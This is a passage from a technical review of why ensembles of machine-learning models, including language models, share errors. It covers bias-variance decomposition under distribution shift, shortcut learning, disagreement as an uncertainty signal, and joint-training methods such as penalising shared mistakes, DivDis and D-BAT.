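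Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) put more effort into each model in *Ten Architectures, One Error*. Their models had to identify the ground cover at each point of an aerial image of farmland, using 204 wavelength bands. The team tuned each of ten architectures, from a random forest to a transformer, over 90 trials, then trained each one five times with different random seeds. They kept the training and test areas apart.

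All ten architectures misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels in all five runs. Even if each missed half the pixels, ten independent classifiers would have only about 38 errors in common in a single run.

In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that all ten models misclassified were cases of mistaking one particular class for another. The two classes are never adjacent in the image, so blurred boundaries can't explain the confusion. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the classes' spectra are too similar to tell apart. If that is right, adding another architecture would not help, but a sensor that measures something else might. However, all ten models learned from the same few thousand pixels, so an unrepresentative training sample could also have caused the shared errors.

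### Language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models, the answers matched about 60% of the time. Among 349 models tested on harder questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks, and every pair was above the random rate.

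In a regression on how often pairs of models matched, coming from the same company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points in the larger group but only 2 in the smaller one. Having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 points in the larger group. More accurate models also matched more often. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the coefficients imply an increase of about 5 points in the larger group and 13 or 14 in the smaller one.

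Some overlap may come from undisclosed ties. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Accurate models' wrong answers could match more often solely because of which questions they miss. These models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors come disproportionately from questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. A pair of accurate models can also be the better choice despite a higher error correlation. If two weak models each fail on 40% of questions with an error correlation of 0.3, they fail together on 23% of questions. Two strong models that each fail on 10% with a correlation of 0.6 fail together on 6.4%.

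Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, measured how much of the overlap remains after accounting for question difficulty. They fitted a statistical model in which every language model has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the language models otherwise answer independently. They subtracted the predicted chance of a right answer from each actual result, then measured how the differences correlated across language models. Most of the correlations that earlier methods had found shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

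But the result depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlations looked like noise. When they added other companies' models, correlations appeared among the OpenAI models. This happens because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the group shares a flaw, the questions that expose it are counted as hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint failure can be fully explained by some set of hidden factors, so the data alone can't show how much of the overlap is due to difficulty.

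The remedy for shared mistakes depends on their cause. A model trained differently might avoid a shared flaw, but a question that is hard for every model may require information that none of them has.

### When a vote loses to the best model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote got 84.3% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, and that no vote can recover the answers the group "knows".

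The models' errors overlap. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average. If 15 models with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual vote fell far short of that.

A vote that loses to its best member is much weaker evidence of correlated errors, because weak members can outvote a strong one, as in Chen's trios, even when errors are independent. If one model is right 99% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all independently, their majority vote is right only 83.5% of the time. Accuracies in the Colombian group also varied widely, from 57.7% to 90.5%. Its vote beat 11 of the 15 members and made about 38% fewer errors than the average member.

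The 98.4% figure is almost no evidence of the group's knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models cluster by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured raw agreement, which is high for any two accurate models, so the clustering doesn't show that the strongest models share unusual mistakes.

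All 15 models missed five of the questions. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Another question, which only one model got right, contained the option "thirty percent (10%)". Adding a sixteenth model would help little with most of these questions, but supplying the missing document might fix one.

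Groups of similarly accurate models give a cleaner test, because there are no weak members to lower the vote's accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses the case of equally accurate models mathematically and shows that the benefit of voting disappears as the correlation between their errors approaches 1.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. Three independent judges who were each right 89% of the time would reach 96.6% by majority vote. Because the jury members were so accurate, the lack of improvement is much clearer evidence of shared errors than the Colombian result.

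### Correlation that comes from the outcome

Forecasting poses a different problem because chance affects whether a forecast looks wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

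However, both errors are calculated from the same outcome, so they can be correlated even when the forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose the answer to half the questions is yes, and two people independently pick random forecasts between 20% and 80% without reading the questions. Both forecasts will be too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Their errors have a correlation of 0.89, which is higher than the figure Spiro found.

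Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but he takes these figures from earlier research. They would be a good answer to this objection if they came from similar questions and used the same definition of error. A better test would compare each model's forecast with the best forecast available at the time, so that an unlucky outcome would not count as a shared mistake. Human forecasters on the site that supplied the questions had about half the squared error of the best model, so the models had room to improve.

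The models' average errors are clearer evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this because calculating it involves subtracting each model's average error. Averaging the three forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

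## What a distribution shift does to an ensemble

Separately trained networks share many mistakes even on data similar to their training data. After a distribution shift, each network usually makes more mistakes, and an ensemble helps only with those its members do not share. A standard formula separates the shared mistakes from the unshared ones.

### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose M models each estimate the probability that an image contains a pedestrian. Write f_m for the estimate of model m on a given image and y for the right answer, 1 or 0. The estimate depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights and which images happened to be in the training set. Let f̄ be the average estimate over everything that chance could have produced. Each model's error then has two parts:

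f_m − y = (f̄ − y) + (f_m − f̄)

The first bracket is the bias, which is the same for every model. The second is the model's own deviation, which averages to zero. An ensemble that averages the M estimates has an error equal to the bias plus the mean of the M deviations. When we square this and take the expected value, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. The squared mean deviation consists of M² products divided by M². In M of these products a deviation multiplies itself, which gives the variance, and in the other M(M − 1) it multiplies another model's deviation, which gives the covariance. So

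expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

As M grows, the error falls towards bias² + covariance. This floor equals the average product of two members' errors, (f₁ − y)(f₂ − y). If the members output only 0 or 1, the floor is the rate at which two members fail together.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Both shifts raise a single model's error from 0.05 to 0.13.

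| | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | One model | Four models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.02 |
| Shift that raises the bias | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.1075 | 0.10 |
| Shift that raises only unshared variance | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.0475 | 0.02 |

Adding members to an ensemble can remove only the part of the error equal to the variance minus the covariance. On familiar data, that part is 0.03 of a total error of 0.05. If the shift raises the bias, the removable part is still 0.03, but the total error rises to 0.13. If the shift only makes the models scatter more, a large enough ensemble removes all of the extra error.

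How an ensemble's error divides between bias and covariance depends on which factors we treat as random. If the training data are fixed and only the random seeds differ, the members' deviations are independent, so their covariance is zero and every shared mistake counts as bias.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) links bias and variance to two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, each colour in a set of coloured digits may go with certain digits during training and with the opposite ones in the test. The shift raises the bias because all the models learned the old relation. In a diversity shift, the inputs are of a new kind. This raises the variance because the training data do little to constrain a network's outputs on inputs far from those data. The variance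 result assumes very wide networks and some other simplifications. New inputs can also raise the bias, since the average network may be wrong about them.

Ramé and colleagues use this analysis to improve weight averaging, which averages the networks' weights instead of their outputs. This produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Weight averaging works only if the networks' weights are compatible, so the researchers start every training run from the same pretrained network and vary other settings, such as the learning rate and how the training images are altered. The method improved on the best previous results on DomainBed, a collection of image tests with distribution shifts, but weight averaging failed on the coloured digits, as expected from the formula.

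*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network tend to be so similar that combining them gives little improvement. Many developers now build on pretrained networks, so an ensemble made with the least training, by fine-tuning one such network several times, may have little unshared variance to remove.

### When a shortcut weakens, disappears or reverses

A shortcut is a feature, such as grass in photos of cows, that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model, which relies on shortcuts, with a robust model, which is trained or designed to avoid them. The robust model is usually less accurate than the standard one before a shift but more accurate after it.

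They assume that the two models' outputs are independent among images of the same class, and that both models are calibrated on familiar data, so that a model is right on 90% of the images where it is 90% confident. If the classes are equally common, the best way to combine two such models is to add their log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). With two classes, the combined prediction is the same as that of the more confident model.

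Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. The robust model goes by the animal's shape, and its confidence is 95% on half of the images and 60% on the rest. The standard model goes by the background, and its confidence is 99% on half of the images and 70% on the rest, regardless of how confident the robust model is. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| What happens to the shortcut | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
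|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (familiar data) | 84.5% | 77.5% | 90.8% |
| It weakens | 75.7% | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| It disappears | 50% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| It reverses | 15.5% | 77.5% | 31.8% |

Kumar and colleagues define weakening as a loss of reliability that affects both models by the same factor. In the table, the actual log-odds of being right are half what a model's confidence implies, so an answer given with 99% confidence is right only 91% of the time. The more confident model is still more reliable, so siding with it is still the better choice.

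If the shortcut disappears, the standard model's output favours neither class, and the ensemble gives the same answer as the robust model. A real shift may weaken the shortcut in some images and remove it from others. In an equal mix of the two middle rows, the standard model scores 62.8%, the robust model 72.8% and the ensemble 79.2%.

When the shortcut reverses, with cows now on sand and camels on grass, the standard model is wrong most often where it is most confident. The ensemble adopts the standard model's predictions in those cases, and its accuracy falls between those of its two members. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general under their assumptions.

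The favourable cases depend on the standard model losing confidence when its shortcut stops working. If the background became pure noise and the standard model stayed as confident as before, the ensemble in the example would score only about 61%, well below the robust model alone. Kumar and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they moved two satellite land-cover classifiers from the rest of the world to Africa. The standard model was more confident than the robust one but about 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still did slightly better than the robust model, with 60.8% against 60.4%.

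Their results on real data follow the predicted pattern. Across eleven natural shifts, such as new places, new species or photographs in place of sketches, the standard model averaged 65.2% accuracy, the robust model 72.3% and the ensemble 74.5%. On three datasets with a reversed shortcut, simple averaging gave the following accuracies on the worst-affected group of examples.

| Task and reversed shortcut | Standard | Ensemble | Robust |
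|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds, by background | 60.4% | 66.9% | 88.1% |
| Contradictory sentences, by words such as "never" | 65.5% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| Toxic comments, by mentions of Christianity | 56.8% | 76.0% | 84.2% |

Calibrating both models on familiar data before combining them raises the ensemble's average on these three from about 72% to about 75%, still well below the robust model's 83%.

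A comparison on some of the datasets used for the eleven natural shifts suggests that nearly all of the gain after the shift came from including a robust model, rather than from variety among the members. After the shift, a pair of standard models scored 68.8%, a pair of robust models 76.2%, and a mixed pair 76.5%. The standard member helped mainly on familiar data, where the mixed pair scored 91.8% and the robust pair 89.7%. Adding a second standard model to the first made little difference: accuracy rose from 77.7% to 78.6% on new kinds of animal and fell from 74.5% to 73.7% on faces with hats.

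A designer also can't find the right mixture by tuning it on familiar data. When Kumar and colleagues weighted the two models to maximise accuracy on familiar data, accuracy after the shift averaged 72.1% across all fourteen datasets, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble. The shortcut improves accuracy on familiar data, so tuning on that data tends to favour the model that uses the shortcut.

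### Whether members learn the same shortcut

Most ensembles contain no robust member. Their developers train the same kind of model several times with different random seeds, and researchers hold two views on how this affects the shortcuts the models learn.

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that each ensemble member picks up different misleading patterns, so averaging partly cancels their effects. The opposite view is that training favours the simplest pattern that fits the data, so members trained on the same data will learn the same shortcut and averaging will preserve it.

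Malinin and colleagues' weather data allow a rough estimate of how much error averaging cancels. They trained ten decision-tree models on tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them on snowy and polar ones at a different time of year. The typical temperature error (root mean square) was 1.60°C for a single model and 1.52°C for the ensemble on familiar data, and 2.60°C and 2.37°C after the shift. Averaging therefore removed about 10% of the squared error on familiar data and 17% after the shift. According to the decomposition, even unlimited members would remove only about 19% of the squared error after the shift. So the members' predictions scattered more after the shift, but about four-fifths of the squared error was common to all of them. Some of that is surely due to weather that no model could have predicted, so shared shortcuts can't explain all of it.

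*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a more direct test because the shortcut is known. Hidayat pasted black silhouettes of handwritten digits onto small photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, so a network could classify every training image correctly by memorising which photographs went with which digit. Memorising became harder as N increased. Hidayat varied N from 1 to 64 and compared single small networks of about 62,000 weights with ensembles of up to eight, repeating each setting 20 times.

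One test kept the same photographs but shuffled which digit they went with. The results depended heavily on N:

- With very few photographs per digit, the networks chose the digit that belonged to the photograph almost every time, and so did the ensemble.
- With four, a single network was right 37.5% of the time and eight networks 42.1%.
- With eight, a single network was right 71.3% of the time and eight networks 88.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 8 to 27 points.
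- With 32 or more, a single network was already right more than 91% of the time, and the ensemble added little.

With eight photographs per digit, the share of answers that matched the photograph's digit fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. (The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the shuffle must have left some digits on photographs that still pointed to the right answer. The real drop in shortcut use is therefore probably steeper.)

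Each view is right for some values of N. An easy shortcut misleads every member, so the error it causes is part of the bias. A shortcut near the limit of what the network can memorise causes different members to err on different images, and averaging removes much of that error. The shortcuts that worry designers are probably closer to the easy kind. Grass, for example, is one texture that recurs in thousands of pictures, whereas Hidayat's networks had to memorise 80 separate photographs in the case where the ensemble helped most.

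The benefit also depended on the loss function. The figures above come from networks trained to minimise squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, a single network was right about 38% of the time with eight photographs per digit, and an ensemble of eight networks did no better. The largest gain at any N was 5.3 points.

A second test placed the digits on photographs that the networks had never seen, so the shortcut was absent instead of misleading. With four photographs per digit in training, the ensemble's accuracy was 67.6% and a single network's was 45.7%. The ensemble's gain was 22 points here but fewer than 5 on shuffled photographs. This is consistent with a misleading shortcut limiting the gain more than an absent one, although the new photographs are also unfamiliar in other ways.

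### An ensemble or one larger network

An ensemble of four networks costs about four times as much to run as one of them, and a designer could spend the same money on a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether an ensemble protects against distribution shift any better than the larger network does.

They relied on an earlier finding that if we plot many networks' accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a line. A method gives "effective robustness" if it puts a network above that line, so that the network does better after the shift than its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

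Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four networks with single networks, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The shifted tests included pictures of the same kinds of objects from another source and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Ensembles were more accurate than their members both before and after the shift. But when accuracy after the shift was plotted against accuracy before it, ensembles and single networks followed the same trend, and the coefficients of the lines fitted to the two groups differed by at most 1%. Mixing architectures did not raise the ensembles above this trend either.

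In one comparison, four copies of a network called ResNet-18 and a single wider network had the same average squared error in their probabilities, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones.

However, some ensembles do better under distribution shift than the line predicts. Kumar and colleagues combined two versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. One was used with text prompts alone, and the other had extra training on ImageNet. Compared with the ImageNet-trained version by itself, averaging the two raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 81.7% to 82.1%, but by 11.5 points on sketches, from 40.5% to 52.0%. One member of this ensemble had learned the task in another way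 and was unusually good on sketches for its ImageNet accuracy. Abe and colleagues' mixed ensembles had no such member, only different architectures trained on the same labelled images.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute the idea that an ensemble is equivalent to a larger network. They trained 100 networks for each of 30 combinations of design and dataset. The ensemble's squared error closely followed a fixed limit plus variance divided by M, the number of members, which is the form the decomposition takes when only the random seeds vary. Adding members shrinks the variance term, while making each network larger changes the average prediction and so moves the limit.

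This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that the two methods give similar results, and it suggests when to choose each, although Wang and Wang tested only familiar data. If most of the error is shared, adding copies can't help, but a better network might. Wang and Wang also show that two networks are enough to estimate the limit, because it depends only on the average product of two members' errors. A designer with labelled data from the new conditions could make the same estimate there before training more members.

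A larger network isn't necessarily safer, either. In the Delft experiments, larger networks memorised more photographs and so relied on the shortcut for longer. With eight photographs per digit, the smallest network classified 71.3% of shuffled photographs correctly, compared with 13.0% and 26.6% for two larger ones. With 16 per digit, the largest network scored 25 points higher than a pair of middle-sized ones with about the same total number of weights, but the confidence interval ran from 7 to 43. Hidayat also excluded some runs of the larger networks because they failed to learn the training task.

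### Disagreement as a warning

Even if an ensemble is wrong after a shift, disagreement among its members could still be a warning. In theory, the training data force the members to agree on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ elsewhere.

Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

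Here a prediction's uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If one member gives 100% to "cow" and another gives 100% to "camel", each has an uncertainty of 0, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from disagreement. If both members give 50% to each label, the ensemble's uncertainty is still 0.5, but none of it comes from disagreement.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared shifted and familiar images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the members disagreed almost equally on both. Disagreement therefore provided hardly any information about the shift beyond what a single network's uncertainty already provided.

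Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that disagreement can be the worse of the two signals. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and mixed the test images with images from nine other sources that showed none of those classes. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability across classes, and energy is a score computed from the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

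| Score | Average over nine sources | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Disagreement among five | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Average entropy of five | 88.1 | 91.7 |
| Energy of one network | 88.6 | 90.8 |
| Average energy of five | 90.2 | 92.4 |

Ensemble members disagree strongly only when they are confident in different answers, and most unfamiliar images make each member unsure. The exception was a set of images that other researchers had picked because they fooled a similar network into confident mistakes, and disagreement was the best score on that set.

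Ensembles were nevertheless better detectors than single networks, and Xia and Bouganis offer a different explanation. Each member's uncertainty acts as a detector of unfamiliar images. The members make different detection errors, and averaging their scores partly cancels those errors. On their account, variety among members helps for the same reason as in ordinary classification. But the choice of score can matter more than the extra networks, since one network's energy score did slightly better than the average entropy of five.

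How much an ensemble disagrees can depend on shortcuts in its training data as well as on how unfamiliar the input is. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then tested them on zeros, which belong to none. When the networks were trained on plain digits, disagreement on the zeros varied widely. When the colour of the training images revealed the group, each network was almost fully confident about the colourless zeros, and the three usually contradicted one another. The zeros were equally unfamiliar to both ensembles, so the difference came from the training data.

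The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that a model becomes unsure when it loses its shortcut. These networks became confident in conflicting answers, and only comparing several of them showed that none had a basis for its answer. But if Wimmer and colleagues had given the zeros a misleading colour instead of removing the colour, the networks would probably have agreed. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members may all learn the same shortcut and then show no conflict.

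Climate forecasting provides the best recent case for disagreement. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The data came from climate simulations running from 1850 to 2100. One ensemble learned from the years up to 1949, another up to 2024, and a third up to 2098. McAfee and Barnes then tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period.

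The average network's forecasts got worse from the early to middle 21st century, and disagreement started to rise around 2040. Both changes were much larger for the two ensembles that had not learned from the later climate. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the networks' own average uncertainty fell slightly as their forecasts got worse, so a system that relied on it would have missed the problem. In the image results, by contrast, individual uncertainty rose with the shift and made disagreement redundant. This may be because El Niño is hard to predict that far ahead in any climate, so a network's uncertainty need not indicate whether the conditions are new to it.

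The ensembles also lost accuracy more slowly than their average member. With squared error, an ensemble's advantage over its average member is mathematically equal to the disagreement, so this isn't separate evidence for disagreement. Disagreement was a poor guide to how much accuracy the ensembles lost. It rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific at the start of the forecast, but the forecasts deteriorated most when they started from La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño. Mariet, in *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, likewise found that measures of disagreement track an ensemble's performance less closely after a shift.

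Disagreement can also help estimate accuracy over a whole dataset. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, for many networks and shifts, the rate at which two networks agree after a shift is roughly a linear function of the rate before it, and accuracy follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels. Suppose that, across many pairs of networks, agreement after the shift is about 1.2 times agreement before it, minus 0.35. A network with 90% accuracy on familiar data should then have about 73% accuracy on the new data. The paper does not present this pattern as universal.

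A reversed shortcut that every member has learned could make the method fail. In the Delft experiment with very few photographs per digit, nearly every answer matched the shuffled photograph, so the networks must have agreed with one another almost all the time, even though most of their answers were wrong.

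## Networks trained together and sub-networks that share weights

Gottschalk and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.6 even between image classifiers that shared neither training images nor architecture. To reduce this overlap, a designer can train the networks together and penalise them for making the same mistakes. The penalty usually makes each network less accurate, so the pair becomes a better backup system only if the networks fail together less often, even though each fails more often.

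### Penalising shared mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues tried this on handwritten letters. Whenever one network misreads a training image, they add a penalty of −log(1 − q) to the loss, the number that training reduces. Here q is the probability that the other network gives to the same wrong answer. If the first network reads an "h" as an "n", the penalty is 0.11 when the second gives "n" a probability of 10%, and 2.30 when it gives 90%. If the second network reads the "h" as a "b", the penalty is almost zero, although both networks are wrong. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

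With two networks and no penalty, joint accuracy was about 93.5%. A mild penalty (λ = 7.5) raised it by almost one percentage point and lowered the error correlation to about 0.5. A very strong penalty (λ = 200) lowered the correlation to just below 0.3, but statistical tests still rejected independence, and the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

The paper defines joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy of the answer obtained by adding the networks' probabilities. The first definition fits the figures better. Two networks with 91.2% accuracy and a correlation of 0.71 are both wrong on 6.5% of images, so at least one is right on 93.5%. In a later experiment, adding the probabilities of two ordinary networks gave only 92% accuracy. The mild penalty therefore probably reduced the share of images that both networks get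 wrong from 6.5% to a little under 6%, which is useful if the system can tell which network is right.

The strong penalty made joint failures more common. If both networks are right 72% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together on about 14% of images. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised the correlation itself and pushed it below zero, but joint performance improved even less than with the first penalty.

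For letters, the mild penalty mainly reduced the correlation on images where the networks were already unsure. The correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 on the least confident eighth of images, but stayed at 0.96 or higher on each of the four most confident eighths. So the penalty did little about confident mistakes, which a system that relies on low confidence as a warning would miss.

The researchers then trained five networks together, with these results:

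| Penalty weight | Mean correlation | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% | 90% |

At the highest penalty weight, one network kept its 91% accuracy while the other four fell to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%. The weak networks also tended to fail on the same images. At least three of the five networks were right on only 64% of images, so the good network alone would have done better. No penalty weight improved the combined answer.

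### When members learn to cancel one another

Joint training trains an ensemble's members on the error of their combined output, which is what users care about, instead of on their individual errors. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that it gave lower accuracy than independent training for all eight network designs they tested on ImageNet, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

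Their explanation starts from the same link between squared error and disagreement that held for the El Niño ensembles:

ensemble error = average member error − disagreement

Joint training minimises the ensemble's squared error, which equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. Disagreement is the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. Joint training therefore does not penalise member error that is matched by an equal amount of disagreement.

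| Member A | Member B | Mean prediction | Average member error | Disagreement | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 26 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 31 | 11 | 21 | 101 | 100 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, one member adds a constant to its prediction and the other subtracts the same constant. The predictions look more diverse but contain no more information. The joint loss is the same for all three rows, whereas independent training would favour the first. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, although it involves no intent.

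Collusion undermines redundancy. If member B fails in the second row, only A's prediction of 26 remains, and the squared error rises from 1 to 36. To test whether members depended on each other in this way, the researchers removed a random 20%, 40% or 60% of them from ensembles trained on tabular data, such as weather records. The error rose little in most ensembles but sharply in those trained jointly or almost jointly. In the jointly trained ensembles, subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of the disagreement, so much of it was the simple kind shown in the table.

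The example doesn't explain why accuracy falls while all the members are still working, because the offsets cancel exactly. Jeffares and colleagues argue that members learn to cancel one another on the training examples but do so less well on new ones. In their image experiments, the gap between training and test loss was larger after joint training. But collusion doesn't always hurt accuracy. On a dataset about Facebook posts, disagreement grew enormously and the test error hardly changed.

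A compromise between independent and joint training is to minimise average member error minus β times disagreement, where β = 0 gives independent training and β = 1 gives joint training. Disagreement usually stayed low until β approached 1, and an ensemble of small image networks had its lowest test loss at an intermediate value. Setting β above 1 is a mistake because training can then lower the loss indefinitely by moving the members further apart. With β = 1.1, for example, the loss is 1, −1.5 and −9 for the three rows of the table.

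### Why the penalty suits small networks better

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles using four methods to encourage or discourage disagreement among their members. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on 29%. Discouraging disagreement hurt most of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better.

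On ImageNet, the penalty slightly reduced the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks, from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with a moderate penalty and 70.2% with a strong one.

Large networks are confident and right on most images. If four networks each give the right class a probability of 99%, they can disagree appreciably more only if at least one of them lowers that probability, which also lowers the average. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, and disagreement can help in those cases. Ideally, a penalty would make networks disagree only where they would otherwise be wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which new images they will misclassify. Abe and colleagues found that most of the extra disagreement was on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

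Two further results support this account. Large networks that predict a number instead of a class did benefit from encouragement, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Classifiers trained to be less confident suffered less from the penalty. The mild gain for letters is also consistent with this account, since Gottschalk and colleagues used very small networks.

The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. But this shift is mild, and large networks still classify most of the images correctly. They would make more mistakes under heavy fog or occlusion, and disagreement might be more useful there.

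Designers can also get variety without a penalty by mixing architectures. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,400 mixed ensembles from networks of similar quality. These did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good, but the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed least. The study judged ensembles by their averaged predictions, so the ranking could differ for a system that needs only one member to be right.

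### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Penalties on the training data also can't separate a shortcut from the intended feature if both predict every training label. In some chest X-ray collections, for instance, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a treatment drain in place. A network that detects the drain can score well and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Even unlabeled examples from the new conditions can expose the difference, because a drain detector and a collapsed-lung detector give different predictions on them.

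*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method called DivDis on this basis. One network computes features, and two or more small output sections, called heads, make predictions from them. Every head has to classify the labelled training images correctly. On the unlabelled images, training minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about another and is zero when they are statistically independent. An optional third term in the training objective keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head can't minimise the mutual information by giving the same answer for every image.

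Lee and colleagues chose independence over simple disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another can rely on exactly the same feature. Suppose the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled images contain all four combinations equally often. A head that classifies by the animal and a head that classifies by the background then give independent answers. But they don't fail like two good backups, because the first head is always right and the second is wrong on half of the images. Averaging their answers gives a tie on that half.

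DivDis therefore selects one head in a second stage. It finds the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, obtains labels for a few of them (16 by default), and keeps the head that is most accurate on these. In the cow example, one label for a cow on sand is enough. In experiments where the shortcut matched the label on every training image, DivDis with 4 labels from the new conditions beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

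The method works best if the shortcut and the real feature are nearly unrelated in the unlabelled data. If 90% of the animals in that data still stand on their usual background, the two ideal heads, one using the background and the other the animal, agree on 90% of the images, and the penalty is more than half its maximum. Training then pushes the heads to disagree even on ordinary images, where both are right, and only the loss on the labelled data counteracts this.

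D-BAT is a similar method from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), whose paper is also called *Agree to Disagree* but is unrelated to Wang and Wang's. It trains whole networks one after another, because training them simultaneously proved unstable. The first network learns in the usual way. The second learns the same labels but also incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on the shifted images. With two classes, the penalty on each image is

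−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

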